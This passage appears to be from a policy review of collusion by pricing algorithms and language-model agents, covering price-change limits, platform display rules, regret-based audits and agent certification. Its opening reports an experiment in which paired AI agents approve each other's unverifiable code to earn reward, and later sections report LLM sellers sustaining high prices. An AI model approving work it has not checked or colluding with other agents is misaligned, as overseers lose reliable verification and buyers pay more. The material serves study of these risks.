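In the experiments above, the sellers shared a market from the start, but a real remedy would usually arrive after prices had settled. *Sticky Collusion* tests changes made after behavior has settled, though with a code-checking task instead of a market. Two agents check each other's work and may approve it only after reading a complete log. The log never fits into the messages they can send, so under the rule they must always reject. But approving usually earns a reward, and many pairs learn to approve anyway. The table shows how often both agents approved after each change.

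| Change once collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for improper approvals | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
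| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Collusion continued after the reward was removed because the agents kept their memories. Erasing both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended the collusion completely. When one agent was replaced and no reward was offered, the new agent always refused to approve, but the remaining agent still approved in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model.

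High prices stay profitable in a pricing market, so the relevant rows are those where the reward continues. In those rows, collusion formed again within five episodes in 43 of 60 runs. Newcomers from a different model family did not prevent this, since collusion returned in 69 of 90 such runs. An agency that orders one firm to replace its agent should therefore expect collusion to return unless the other firms' agents change too.

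The comparison with pricing is loose, because high prices do not have as simple a cause as the faulty approvals did. These agents were adapting to a rule they could not follow while doing their job, and they almost entirely stopped approving faulty work once longer messages made the rule workable. The project's own pricing pilot could not separate persistence from inertia, because its fresh agents did not start from competitive prices.

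### Who could change the market, and at what cost

Merger control can only preserve existing sellers, and it applies only when firms propose to merge. The results of Keppo and colleagues do not identify a safe number of sellers, since going from four sellers to three raised the price by 0.37, while going from three to two lowered it by 0.20. An authority would learn more by testing the agents that would remain after the merger. Keppo and colleagues also suggest asking whether the merger would give pricing agents the same objectives, since a mix of patient and impatient sellers kept prices lower. Blocking a merger would also forgo any efficiency gains from combining the firms.

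A public body that buys through tenders can invite more bidders, or bidders with different pricing systems. Tenders resemble the model of Collina and colleagues because the lowest bid wins everything. But with three bidders, a single low-regret bidder guarantees only that the price stays below about 70 percent of the maximum.

A publicly run seller could do what Garra's entrant did. In the pricing game, that entrant would serve about 21 of 100 possible buyers and earn about 10 per period above its unit costs, so taxpayers would cover only any fixed costs beyond that. The two agents' profits would fall from about 31 each to 12, which might drive one of them out. The public seller would need a pricing rule that does not follow rivals' prices, such as its own cost plus a fixed mark-up, and a badly chosen mark-up would weaken the effect. Field evidence suggests that one independent seller can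 keep margins down. Keppo and colleagues cite a study by Assad and three co-authors, which found that margins at German petrol stations rose only when all local competitors had adopted pricing software.

An agency or platform could also limit how many competitors use the same pricing vendor. The limit would have to cover the underlying model too, because two vendors may build on the same one. Eschenbaum and colleagues warn that firms could also coordinate at the design stage, by designing separate algorithms in similar ways. They found that Q-learning algorithms could keep colluding with new partners when the designers let each algorithm see only its own past price.

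Forcing firms to switch models can also raise prices. In Lee's experiment, replacing two of four DeepSeek sellers with Gemini sellers made the market more diverse and raised the average price from 1.51 to 1.82. The agency would have to test each combination before requiring it, and test again whenever a firm changed its model.

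## Rules on price changes and on which seller buyers see first

Testing every combination of pricing agents would take time and access that few agencies or platforms have. Two kinds of market rule avoid the need for this testing, because they apply to sellers however they set prices. An authority can limit price changes, so that a seller that undercuts its rivals keeps the extra customers for longer. Or a platform can show buyers the cheaper sellers first, so that undercutting wins more customers. No one appears to have tested either rule on language-model sellers. The evidence comes from theory, simpler algorithms and human sellers, and it is more encouraging for showing cheaper sellers first than for limiting price changes.

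### Holding prices still

Rules can limit how often sellers change prices, by requiring them to keep each price for a set time, or how far they can move a price at once. Rules can also limit only price increases, leaving sellers free to cut prices at any time.

If all sellers must hold their prices for k periods, a rival can answer an undercut only k periods later. As with a k-period delay in seeing rivals' prices, sellers can then sustain collusion when

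δᵏ ≥ 0.39, or δ ≥ 0.39^(1/k).

The required δ is 0.83 when k is 5 and 0.95 when k is 20. Real firms are more patient than either value requires. If a firm discounts the future at 10 percent a year, undercutting would become profitable only if the rival took nearly ten years to respond. A rule that holds prices fixed for a day or a week therefore cannot make sellers compete if they calculate whether undercutting is profitable, though it might still affect agents that do not calculate this.

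Limiting the size of price changes reduces both the gain from undercutting and the punishment for it. If prices in the pricing game can move by at most five cents per period, a seller that cuts from 1.925 to 1.875 gains only 2.33 in the first period, compared with 7.42 from the best unrestricted cut. But its rival can also cut by only five cents at a time, so the two take nine periods to reach the competitive price, and the seller that cut first stays ahead for the first three. The discount factor δ needed for collusion rises from 0.39 to about 0.70, still far below a normal firm's δ.

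Small steps may also help language-model agents raise prices together. Bichler and colleagues paired one agent with a simple program that raised its price by one step after a period with a sale and lowered it by one step after a period without one. The cheaper seller won every buyer, and sellers with equal prices split the sales. The agent matched the program's price from period 3 onward. Each tie counted as a sale for the program, so it kept raising its price, and both sellers reached the price ceiling in period 21. This was a single run, but a rule limiting price changes to one step per period would not have changed it.

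### When slow prices help sellers

A limit on how often sellers can change prices gives an undercutting seller more time only if all sellers reprice at the same moment. Suppose each price must stand for two periods. If both sellers reprice together, the one that undercuts gains 7.42 in each period, or 14.84 in total, before its rival can react. If they take turns, the rival reprices after one period, while the first seller must still charge 1.662. The rival's most profitable reply is 1.555, which leaves the first seller with 23.7 in that period, about 10 less than if it had never cut its price. Undercutting therefore loses money over the two periods, even though the rival has only pursued its immediate profit.

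Maskin and Tirole showed in 1988 that sellers who take turns setting prices can keep them high in this way. Their model also allows Edgeworth cycles, in which sellers undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price and the other follows. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) describes an experiment by Klein in which sellers of identical products took turns changing prices using Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm. They learned Edgeworth cycles and earned more than competitive profits.

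Synchronizing price changes does not always prevent collusion either. Conjeaud and colleagues found that Q-learning sellers colluded at any degree of synchronization when they could see their rival's current price.

The economists Brown and MacKay have shown that differences in speed can raise prices without collusion. In the pricing game, suppose seller 1 reprices once a week, while seller 2 reprices every hour and always picks its most profitable reply. Seller 1 knows that seller 2 will follow any price cut almost at once, so it earns the most by charging about 1.64. Seller 2 then charges about 1.55. They earn 23.7 and 29.5 per period, both more than the 22.29 they would each earn if they repriced at the same speed and competed. A frequency limit that applied equally to both would remove this advantage, so neither seller would ask for one.

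A limit on price increases delays the return to high prices after a price cut, but a rival can still punish the cut at once by lowering its own price. Suppose sellers may raise prices only at noon and one of them undercuts at 1 p.m. It gains 7.42 for an hour. If its rival then drops to the competitive price, both are stuck with low prices for the remaining 22 hours, which costs the first seller about 250. A cut at 11 a.m. brings the same gain, but both sellers can raise their prices again an hour later. The rule therefore discourages price cuts early in the cycle and encourages them late in it.

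Letting sellers cut prices within the hour but not raise them until the next day also gives sellers who are unsure about their costs or demand a reason to start high, because they can correct a price that is too high sooner than one that is too low.

### What happened at petrol stations

Fuel markets provide the best field evidence because several governments have restricted price changes there. Western Australia limits stations to one price change a day. *Ölpreisschock und Kraftstoffpreise* (Breiderhoff and Dewenter, 2026) reports that prices fell at first because the rule disrupted coordination between stations. The stations then adapted and coordinated again, and the only lasting effect was that prices fluctuated less. Conjeaud and colleagues report a less favourable consensus, that prices rose.

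From 2009, Austria let fuel stations raise prices only once a day, at midnight, and in 2011 it moved the time to noon. The rule made prices steadier, but studies differ on whether it lowered them. One study cited by Breiderhoff and Dewenter found that the 2009 rule lowered prices, mainly for petrol, and that the effect shrank over time. Another found no significant effect from the 2009 rule but lower prices after the 2011 change. Austria also introduced a price-comparison site within months of the 2011 change, so researchers cannot cleanly separate the effects of the two.

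Germany adopted the Austrian model on 1 April 2026, after war with Iran drove up oil prices. Stations may raise prices only at noon but may cut them at any time. Before the rule, stations changed prices more than 20 times a day and went through seven or eight price cycles. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the two weeks before the rule with the two weeks after it at about 15,000 stations. It measures each station's margin, which is its price before tax minus the wholesale price of fuel.

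Petrol margins rose by 5.7 to 6.4 cents per liter, depending on the controls, with a margin of error of about 2.5 cents. Estimates for diesel ranged from 2.3 to 3.1 cents, but diesel margins varied so much that the increases could easily be due to chance. Prices now peak just after noon and are lowest from about 7 a.m. until noon. This pattern is consistent with price cuts being safest shortly before everyone can raise prices again, but an ordinary Edgeworth cycle lasting a day would look much the same.

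The rule may not have caused the whole rise in petrol margins. It applied to every German station, so Jung and colleagues had no comparison group, and the weeks after it took effect included Easter. Breiderhoff and Dewenter also note that fuel prices tend to follow oil prices up quickly and down slowly. If wholesale prices were starting to fall in April, margins would have widened for a while even without the rule. The data cover prices but not sales, so the average doesn't account for drivers who switched to filling up in the morning and may have lost less.

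Later reports do not show that the rule lowered prices. According to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, the government's first evaluation found that fuel had probably not become cheaper but that prices were steadier, with only six or seven changes. Express reported in *Wirkt preistreibend* (August 2026) that about two-thirds of independent stations surveyed wanted the rule abolished, although Jung and colleagues had found that margins rose most at small and independent stations. By late September, a proposal to abolish it was before the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, as ntv reported in *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026).

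A rule like this is easy to monitor because an authority needs only a record of prices, not an estimate of costs. Sellers still break it. Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel* reports that Germany's Federal Cartel Office had recorded many deviations, which state authorities were investigating. Germany already had a price record because it required stations to report their prices in near real time. An online marketplace could refuse a forbidden price change, but an agency that oversees independent web shops would first have to build such a record.

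### Showing the cheapest sellers

A display rule makes undercutting more profitable rather than delaying rivals' response to it. *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies platforms that reward price cuts with more exposure to buyers. Under the simplest rule, price-directed prominence, each buyer sees only the k cheapest of n sellers. If several sellers tie for the last spot, the platform picks among them at random.

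Whether buyers benefit from seeing only the k cheapest sellers depends on whether the sellers were already competing. Competing sellers undercut each other until their prices reach cost, because a seller outside the cheapest k sells nothing. Buyers lose some choice but gain overall as long as the platform shows more than about 37 percent of the sellers. If the sellers collude fully and are patient enough to keep doing so, they can all charge the same high price and let chance decide which of them are shown. That price is a little lower than it would be if every seller were shown, but not by enough to make up for the lost choice.

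For the two-seller pricing game, the demand formula gives these results:

| Sellers' behavior | Sellers shown | Price | Buyer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Both | 1.473 | 71.5 |
| Competition | Cheaper one only | 1.00 | 100.5 |
| Full collusion | Both | 1.925 | 32.7 |
| Full collusion | Cheaper one only | 1.80 | 29.1 |

The rule therefore helps most in the markets that need it least. Where sellers already compete, it also pushes prices too low, down to unit cost, which could drive some sellers out of the market.

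Austria's official fuel-price site lists the ten stations nearest any location but shows prices for only the five cheapest, so stations have to compete for a place among those five. Breiderhoff and Dewenter expect this to make coordination harder, but note that private apps now show more prices. A shopping platform has more control than the Austrian site, because drivers can still go to a station whose price the site doesn't show.

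Johnson and colleagues tested the rule in their 2020 working paper on pairs of Q-learning sellers in the same pricing game, with a discount factor of 0.95. Under the rule, the platform showed some buyers both sellers and the rest only the cheaper one. Without it, the sellers' average price was 1.682. When every buyer saw only the cheaper seller, the price fell by 7 percent, but buyer surplus fell by about 7 percent too.

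The rule worked better when buyers considered the two products closer substitutes (μ = 0.05 instead of 0.25). The price fell by 8 percent and buyer surplus rose by 35 percent, because buyers lost little by seeing only one of two similar products. But with three sellers, the rule almost never helped buyers at either level of similarity. When sellers were less patient (a discount factor of 0.85), buyers did gain whenever at least 73 percent of them saw only one seller.

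### Rewarding past price cuts

Johnson and colleagues designed a second rule, dynamic price-directed prominence, to protect a seller from retaliation after it cuts its price. The platform gives the display slot to the cheapest seller. That seller keeps the slot as long as it does not raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a fixed amount.

The pricing game shows why this can break up collusion. Two sellers that share the slot at the monopoly price of 1.80 earn an average of 27.6 each per period. Suppose the cushion is 0.30 and no seller will charge less than its cost of 1. One seller can take the slot by cutting its price slightly. Even if it later has to lower its price to 1.30, it keeps the slot, because a rival would have to sell at a loss to undercut it by more than 0.30. At 1.30 it sells to 94 of 100 possible buyers and earns 28.3 per period indefinitely, which is more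 than it earned by colluding. Both sellers have this incentive, so even very patient sellers cannot keep sharing the slot.

In the simulations, the dynamic rule lowered prices more than simple prominence did. The table shows the changes compared with having no display rule. Results for the dynamic rule depend on the share of buyers who see only one seller, and the table uses the share that gave the best result.

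| Rule | Price, μ = 0.25 | Buyer surplus, μ = 0.25 | Price, μ = 0.05 | Buyer surplus, μ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prominence | −7% | −7% | −8% | +35% |
| Dynamic prominence | −18% | +25% | −15% | +75% |

With μ = 0.25, the dynamic rule brought the price to about 1.38, below the original competitive price of 1.473. The usual price index is misleading here, because almost all buyers saw only one product. The rule undid most of the harm from high prices, but buyers' surplus was still roughly 65, compared with 71.5 when two sellers compete and buyers can see both.

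Johnson and colleagues then let the algorithms track which seller held the slot. Buyer surplus rose by 50 percent, compared with 25 percent without tracking, and exceeded its level under ordinary competition. A platform that uses such a rule should therefore tell sellers how it works and which of them holds the slot. Publishing a price limit has the opposite effect, because knowing the limit helps sellers charge up to it.

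The results were fairly robust to how the algorithms learned. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings with μ = 0.25, the dynamic rule helped buyers in 68 percent and simple prominence in 13 percent. With three sellers, the dynamic rule helped in 98 percent and simple prominence in zero percent. Most of these gains were smaller than the largest in the table. With three sellers and the standard settings, buyer surplus rose by at most 13 percent.

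However, the standard algorithms did badly when the platform showed every buyer only one seller. The other seller then sold nothing at a wide range of prices, so it had no way to learn that a lower price would help. A cushion that was too large caused the same problem. At a discount factor of 0.99, the highest tested, no version of the dynamic rule benefited buyers, although in theory it should work however patient the sellers are. This matters for language-model agents told to maximize long-run profit.

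Showing more than one seller would restore some choice, but it weakens the theoretical guarantee. In the *Supplement to “Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms”* (2023), Johnson and colleagues prove that prices still fall to cost with k displayed sellers if

k(k − 1) × e^(a/μ) < n − k

and the cushion is large enough. With the quality and μ of the pricing game, a platform that displayed two sellers would need almost 6,000 sellers to meet this condition. The rule might work with far fewer, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The supplement also describes a version in which the platform reopens the slot at random times. Prices can still fall to cost if the slot usually stays with its holder for long enough to be worth fighting over.

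A platform could also let software learn a display rule by trial and error. Keppo and colleagues cite work by Brero and colleagues (2022) that takes this approach. The platform chooses its rule first, the sellers' algorithms adapt to it, and reinforcement learning adjusts the rule to benefit buyers. The aim is to prevent collusion without the hand-written dynamic rule's limit of one seller per buyer. A learned rule is harder to explain to sellers, though, and explaining the rule may be part of why it works.

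### What the platform wants

A learned rule is optimized for the goal the platform sets. *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces* (Courthoud, 2021) studied a platform that used reinforcement learning to decide which products to make prominent, with the goal of maximizing its own profit. The effect on collusion depended on whether the platform charged sellers by the quantity they sold or took a share of their profits.

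Many marketplaces instead take a percentage of each sale. In the pricing game, total revenue is highest when both sellers charge about 1.73, which is more than halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Q-learning sellers that charge 1.682 are already close to the price that maximizes such a platform's commission. If the dynamic rule left every buyer with one seller charging 1.38, the platform's commission would fall by about 14 percent. A platform that charges a fixed fee per item would earn about 5 percent more, because more buyers would purchase.

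A better deal for buyers might attract more of them. Johnson and colleagues calculated how much the number of buyers would have to grow to keep a platform's revenue constant if 70 percent of buyers saw only one seller. With μ = 0.25, it would have to grow by 2 percent for every 1 percent rise in buyer surplus. With μ = 0.05, which makes the products closer substitutes, 0.3 percent would be enough. Platforms that sell close substitutes are therefore the most likely to adopt the dynamic rule voluntarily.

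High seller costs can also align the platform's interests with buyers'. When costs are high enough, collusive prices exceed the level that brings in the most revenue, so a display rule that lowers prices can raise the platform's commission. Simple prominence never raises the commission in a fully collusive market, because it reduces sales as well as prices.

A platform with the wrong incentives could raise prices through the order in which it shows sellers. FREE Policy Briefs' *Optimal Recommendation System with Competing Sellers* (2021) points out that commission can tempt a platform to recommend the most expensive of several similar sellers, at the risk of driving customers away. *The Limits of Search Algorithms* (2025) analyzes a platform that suggests prices and ranks a seller second if it charges any other price. The harder it is for buyers to search, the more a seller loses by being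 ranked second, and the wider the range of prices the platform can enforce. Basing the platform's revenue on sellers' sales instead of their profits can bring its interests closer to those of buyers.

A platform can also end undercutting by making one seller prominent, much as Amazon does with its Buy Box, the default offer on a product page. Friedler, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Price Stability and Improved Buyer Utility with Presentation Design*, model a market in which sellers that are equally easy to find keep undercutting each other and prices never settle. Making one seller prominent can stabilize prices in this market. Stable prices are not necessarily high, but an agency should not assume that a rule favoring one seller promotes competition. It would need to know how the platform chooses that seller and whether the seller keeps its place after raising its price.

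### How language-model sellers might respond

Keppo and colleagues note that researchers designed these platform rules around how Q-learning algorithms behave. Language-model agents learn much faster and can read an explanation of a rule, so they may have less difficulty discovering that a lower price wins the slot. They may also recognize sooner that they can share the slot by charging the same price.

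Showing every buyer only the cheapest seller creates a market where the lowest price wins every sale. Bichler and colleagues tested a market of this kind, which provides the closest evidence on simple prominence. Agents with full price histories charged less than in the ordinary pricing game but still kept prices well above the competitive level, even though they had more to gain from undercutting. Dynamic prominence might work better because it also protects the undercutting seller from retaliation, which these agents write about fearing.

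There is even less evidence about limiting how often sellers can change prices. Bichler and colleagues found that agents that decided only every 25 or 50 periods priced closer to the competitive level. But those agents also read summarized records, and their prices still changed every period because software drew a new one each time.

Both rules would be easy to test directly in the pricing game. A researcher could make two agents hold each price for five periods, first with both changing prices at the same time and then with the two taking turns, using the same data and prompts. For the dynamic rule, the researcher could give the slot to the cheaper agent and vary whether the agents know who holds it. Both tests should start at high prices.

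## Auditing and certifying pricing agents

Rules on display and price changes apply to all sellers alike, but an agency must decide whether a particular seller is overcharging before it fines the seller, clears it of suspicion or approves its pricing agent. The agency can examine the seller's price and sales records, run the agent in a test market, or read what the agent writes before it sets a price. Records show how the seller behaved in its real market, but only in situations that arose there. An auditor can choose the situations in a test market, but the agent may behave differently once a firm deploys it. The agent's written reasoning is the easiest of the three kinds of evidence to collect, but it is also the least reliable.

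### Measuring regret from price records

An auditor rarely knows the competitive price. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose checking instead whether the seller earned as much as it could have, given its rivals' prices. They measure the shortfall as regret, the extra profit that a different pricing rule would have earned against the same rival prices.

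If both sellers in the pricing game charge 1.70, each earns 30.42. Either seller's best reply to a rival charging 1.70 is about 1.57, which would earn 32.13, so each has a regret of about 1.7 per period. The table repeats the calculation for other prices, and its last column gives the unit cost at which each price would be the competitive one.

| Price charged by both sellers | Best reply | Regret per period | Profit index | Cost that would make the price competitive |
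|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 1.33 | 5.8 | −1.77 | 0.55 |
| 1.473 (competitive) | 1.473 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.60 | 1.53 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 1.14 |
| 1.70 | 1.57 | 1.7 | 0.71 | 1.26 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 1.66 | 7.4 | 1 | 1.53 |
| 2.35 | 1.76 | 29.2 | 0.00 | 2.05 |

Measuring regret with rivals' prices held fixed exposes collusion because it leaves out the retaliation that keeps a colluding seller from making profitable price cuts. A competing seller has little regret because it has already made any such cuts. In a 1988 case that Hartline and colleagues cite, Judge Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to ignore how its rivals would probably respond to its prices. A limit on regret is close to such an order, and a regulator can check whether a seller meets it. Hartline and colleagues reject a related measure, policy regret, which accounts for rivals' reactions, because two colluding sellers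 could both score well on it if any price cut would have set off a price war.

Regret also detects bad pricing that the profit index misses. Two sellers pricing at 2.35 have a profit index of zero but a regret of 29, and sellers whose prices a remedy has pushed down to 1.04 have a regret of nearly 6. An agent that prices badly would therefore fail the audit even if it had not colluded. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing algorithms are available and a firm has no sound reason to use a bad one. Buyers also have little reason to object, since they pay the same high price whether it results from collusion or bad pricing.

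The audit has to use swap regret, which Hartline and colleagues call calibrated regret. It measures how much more the seller could have earned by replacing each of its prices separately. In their example, one seller can recognize buyers who don't value either product highly. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so its ordinary regret is not positive. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 every time it charged 0.66, so its swap regret is positive.

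Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that ordinary regret fails as a test for collusion even when no seller has private information. They construct a market where one seller leads another into high prices for a substantial share of periods and both earn more than they would under competition, yet both sellers' ordinary regret shrinks to zero. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) mentions ordinary regret as a possible basis for regulation, but an audit based on it would pass both of these sellers. While prices stay high, swap regret can shrink to zero for one of the sellers but not both, so a regulator using swap regret has to audit every seller in the market.

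### The data and the guarantee

For each period, the auditor needs the price, the units sold and the probability that the seller's software would have chosen each possible price. The auditor doesn't need rivals' prices or anyone's source code. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* counts this as an advantage, because firms can keep their software secret and go on improving it.

The probabilities let the auditor estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. Suppose the software chooses a price of 1.60 with a probability of 2 percent. When it chooses 1.60 and sells 40 units, the auditor records 40/0.02 = 2,000 units at that price. In every other period, the auditor records zero units at 1.60. The average is correct because 2,000 units in 2 percent of periods is 40 units per period.

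The regulator chooses a regret limit r and an error rate α. Given enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α. A seller fails with at least the same probability if its regret is 2r or more at every unit cost the regulator considers possible. A seller with regret between r and 2r may pass or fail. The auditor adds a margin of error to the estimate, so a seller that supplies too little data fails.

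The guarantee holds once the number of periods reaches

2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest of them and π is the smallest probability with which the seller uses any price. The formula counts sales as a share of possible buyers, so r has to be on the same scale. Take ten prices up to 2.00, each with a probability of at least 1 percent, and an error rate of 5 percent. To be sure of failing two sellers at the monopoly price, the regulator would set r at half of 7.4, which is 0.037 per possible buyer. The formula then asks for about 49 billion periods. Even a shop that drew a new price for each of a million daily visitors would need 135 years.

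That number covers the worst case, in which demand may change in any way from one period to the next. An ordinary market should need far fewer periods. In Hartline, Wang and Zhang's simulation, a million periods were enough for the estimate to show high regret when the auditor knew the seller's cost. They still recommend the method mainly for online markets with very frequent sales. A shop that reprices daily could not supply enough data.

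Language-model agents raise a further difficulty because they tend to settle on one price. The 2024 audit requires the seller to use every price now and then. The 2025 version drops this requirement, but the auditor must make the least favorable assumption about prices the seller never used. The auditor assumes that sales would have been as high as at the nearest lower price the seller did use or, if there was none, that every buyer would have bought. With a price ceiling of 2.00, an agent that always charged 1.473 would fail, because the auditor would have to assume that it could have charged 2.00 and still sold 47.1 units, earning an extra 24.8 per period.

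A firm can solve this with a small program that occasionally replaces the agent's price with a random one. If the program uses each of ten prices between 1.10 and 2.00 in 1 percent of periods, it overrides the agent a tenth of the time. Against a rival at the competitive price, this costs the seller about 0.6 per period, or nearly 3 percent of its profit, and the loss counts as regret. The regulator therefore has to set r at 0.6 or higher for honest sellers to pass, and a seller is then nearly certain to fail only if its regret reaches at least 1.2. Two sellers that colluded at 1.60 and added the same random prices would each have a regret of about 1.2, so even with unlimited data, mild collusion is at the limit of what the audit can detect.

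### High prices that pass and honest sellers that fail

The regulator usually knows only a range for the seller's cost, so the auditor uses the cost in that range that gives the seller the lowest regret. If the true cost is 1.00 but the range extends to 1.10, the measured regret of two sellers charging 1.70 falls from 1.7 to 0.7. If the range extends to 1.26, their measured regret falls to zero. For sellers charging the monopoly price, it falls to zero only if the range reaches 1.53. The audit can therefore detect full collusion with a rough estimate of costs, but it needs an accurate estimate to detect moderate collusion.

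Hartline, Wang and Zhang found this problem in a simulation of two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20. The sellers usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive outcome. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 per period at its true cost, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a regret limit of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost and pass if the regulator thought 0.30 was possible. The firm would not have had to lie about its cost to pass, because the algorithm had used the true cost throughout.

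The researchers suggest that investigators narrow the range by studying the industry. Suppliers of pricing software could also be required to log the costs that firms enter. This turns an automatic prohibition (a *per se* rule) into one that also requires judging the particular market (the rule of reason).

Sellers can also pass if they ignore information that would have led them to charge less, because the auditor can't see information that never affected a price. The result also applies only to the period under audit. A seller that tossed a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm would pass if the coin selected the competitive one. Hartline and colleagues defend this by arguing that observable data can't reveal what the seller would have done otherwise.

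The audit can also fail sellers that aren't colluding. The seller that reprices once a week, for example, charges about 1.64 because its rival, which reprices every hour, will follow any cut. With the rival at about 1.55, the slower seller's regret is about 1.6, almost the same as that of a seller colluding at 1.70. Yet it has no agreement and isn't being punished for anything; it has only taken its rival's speed into account. Buyers pay more than they would under competition, but fining the slower seller would be strange when the faster one earns more and has no regret.

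### Random audits and false accusations

An agency that can't audit every seller all the time could pick sellers at random. The penalty, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, then has to cover the gain from collusion, which is 11.46 per period at the monopoly price. If the agency audits 2 percent of periods and examines only the current price, the penalty has to be

11.46 / 0.02 = 573,

or 17 periods of monopoly profit. If audits miss half the cases, the penalty has to be 1,146, or 34 periods of profit.

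These sums are less extreme if the auditor also examines past records. With a 2 percent chance of an audit per period, audits come 50 periods apart on average, and a colluding seller gains 573 in that time. An agency could therefore remove the incentive to collude by taking back only what the seller had gained since the last audit. It would still have to double the amount if it missed half the cases.

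False accusations make large penalties harder to justify. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 audited sellers are colluding, and the audit catches half of them but also wrongly accuses 5 percent of the honest ones. The agency would accuse 50 colluding sellers and 45 honest ones. With a penalty of 1,146, an honest seller would expect to lose about 1.15 per period, or 5 percent of its competitive profit. The risk to honest sellers also weakens deterrence, because competing no longer protects a seller completely. To restore the full incentive, the agency would have to raise the penalty to

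11.46 / [0.02 × (0.50 − 0.05)] = 1,273.

It would be safer to treat a failed audit as grounds for investigating the seller's costs and its agent, and to penalize the seller only after that. The investigation would also identify cases like the slow seller above.

No one appears to have tested random audits on language-model sellers. The nearest experiment is Garra's, but its software deducted the expected penalty every period, so the agents never experienced a rare, large fine, and they might respond differently to one. An agent that reads 100 periods of history has a 13 percent chance of seeing no audit, and an agent that does see one still has little to learn from. When audits are rare, the firm probably has to learn from them and then change the agent.

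*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) offers some evidence on oversight in general. Buyers and sellers both made offers, and GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted for the sellers. Regulatory oversight could reduce coordinated pricing, but urgency could sustain the coordination even under oversight. An audit program that works under normal conditions might therefore fail when firms put their agents under pressure.

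### Running the agent in a test market

Courts look for an agreement partly because they can't examine a manager's thinking to learn how the manager would have reacted to a price cut. Authorities can examine software more directly. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argues that collusion by independent pricing programs does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act and proposes making it unlawful by prohibiting pricing algorithms with certain properties. Authorities could check for these properties by reading the source code or by feeding the program chosen inputs and observing its prices. A language model's code and weights reveal very little about how it will price, so authorities would have to rely on testing.

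Testing can show whether a seller would punish a rival, which price records often can't. Fish and colleagues had found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, which they treated as a sign of punishment. Tran and Yu repeated the analysis with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and told it that only the current period mattered, so it had no reason to punish anyone. The coefficient for this tendency was 0.21, twice what Fish and colleagues had found for GPT-4 with prompt P1. Ordinary competition also produces this pattern, since a seller that cares only about current profit responds to a rival's price cut with a cut 29 to 44 percent as large, depending on the prices and the size of the rival's cut.

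Tran and Yu avoid this confusion by forcing one seller to cut its price in a copy of the market. They count the other seller's response as punishment only if it exceeds what a seller maximizing current profit would do. They first checked that the test could detect agents known to punish. A Qwen3-8B agent instructed to punish cut its price by 1.72 times the rival's cut, and the rival lost money.

Among nine untrained pricing agents without such instructions, only GPT-5.2 appeared to punish rivals' price cuts. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, whereas a seller maximizing current profit would have followed only 37 percent of it. But an agent can have the strategy needed for collusion without reaching a collusive price. Only two of GPT-5.2's eight markets reached prices typical of a cartel, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level.

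The result of a forced price cut affects the choice of remedy. In two of the trained pairs described earlier, every seller charged 2.00 and had a regret of about 10 per period, so all four sellers would fail a regret audit. But the sellers matched price cuts in only one of the pairs. A remedy that weakens retaliation, such as hiding rivals' prices, might help with that pair. The agents in the other pair already face no retaliation, so someone would have to correct how they set prices.

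A test that uses a single price cut lasting one period would miss an agent that punishes only large or repeated cuts. The auditor also needs copies of the agent that behave identically until the cut. When Tran and Yu ran models on their own servers, two untouched copies gave the same answer in 94 to 98 percent of calls. Through OpenAI's online service, the copies agreed in only 23 to 45 percent. An auditor without the model's weights will therefore need many more runs to distinguish a response to the cut from random variation.

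Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, freeze both sellers' algorithms and record which pair of prices follows each possible pair of past prices. A small version of the pricing game with three possible prices has nine pairs. Under competition, all nine lead straight to the competitive price. In their examples of collusion, most pairs lead first to a low punishment price and only then back to the high price. An auditor can see this bottleneck without knowing costs, demand or the competitive price.

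Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learning algorithms with 15 possible prices, the three best measures of this pattern had correlations with the profit index of 0.57 to 0.67 in absolute value. That would help an agency decide where to investigate but is too weak to establish guilt. The measures also miss sellers that punish forever, because the market never returns to the high price and the map looks competitive. In the small game, 27 of the 28 stable outcomes that looked competitive contained a hidden threat of permanent punishment.

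The researchers have not applied the method to language models, and doing so would be hard. A Q-learning algorithm with 15 prices and a memory of one period faces 225 situations. A language model that reads 100 periods of prices and its own notes faces too many to list, and it may respond differently to the same one each time.

### Certifying an agent before use

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues propose that firms should have to prove their agents competitive before using them. They leave the full design to others but set out four principles:

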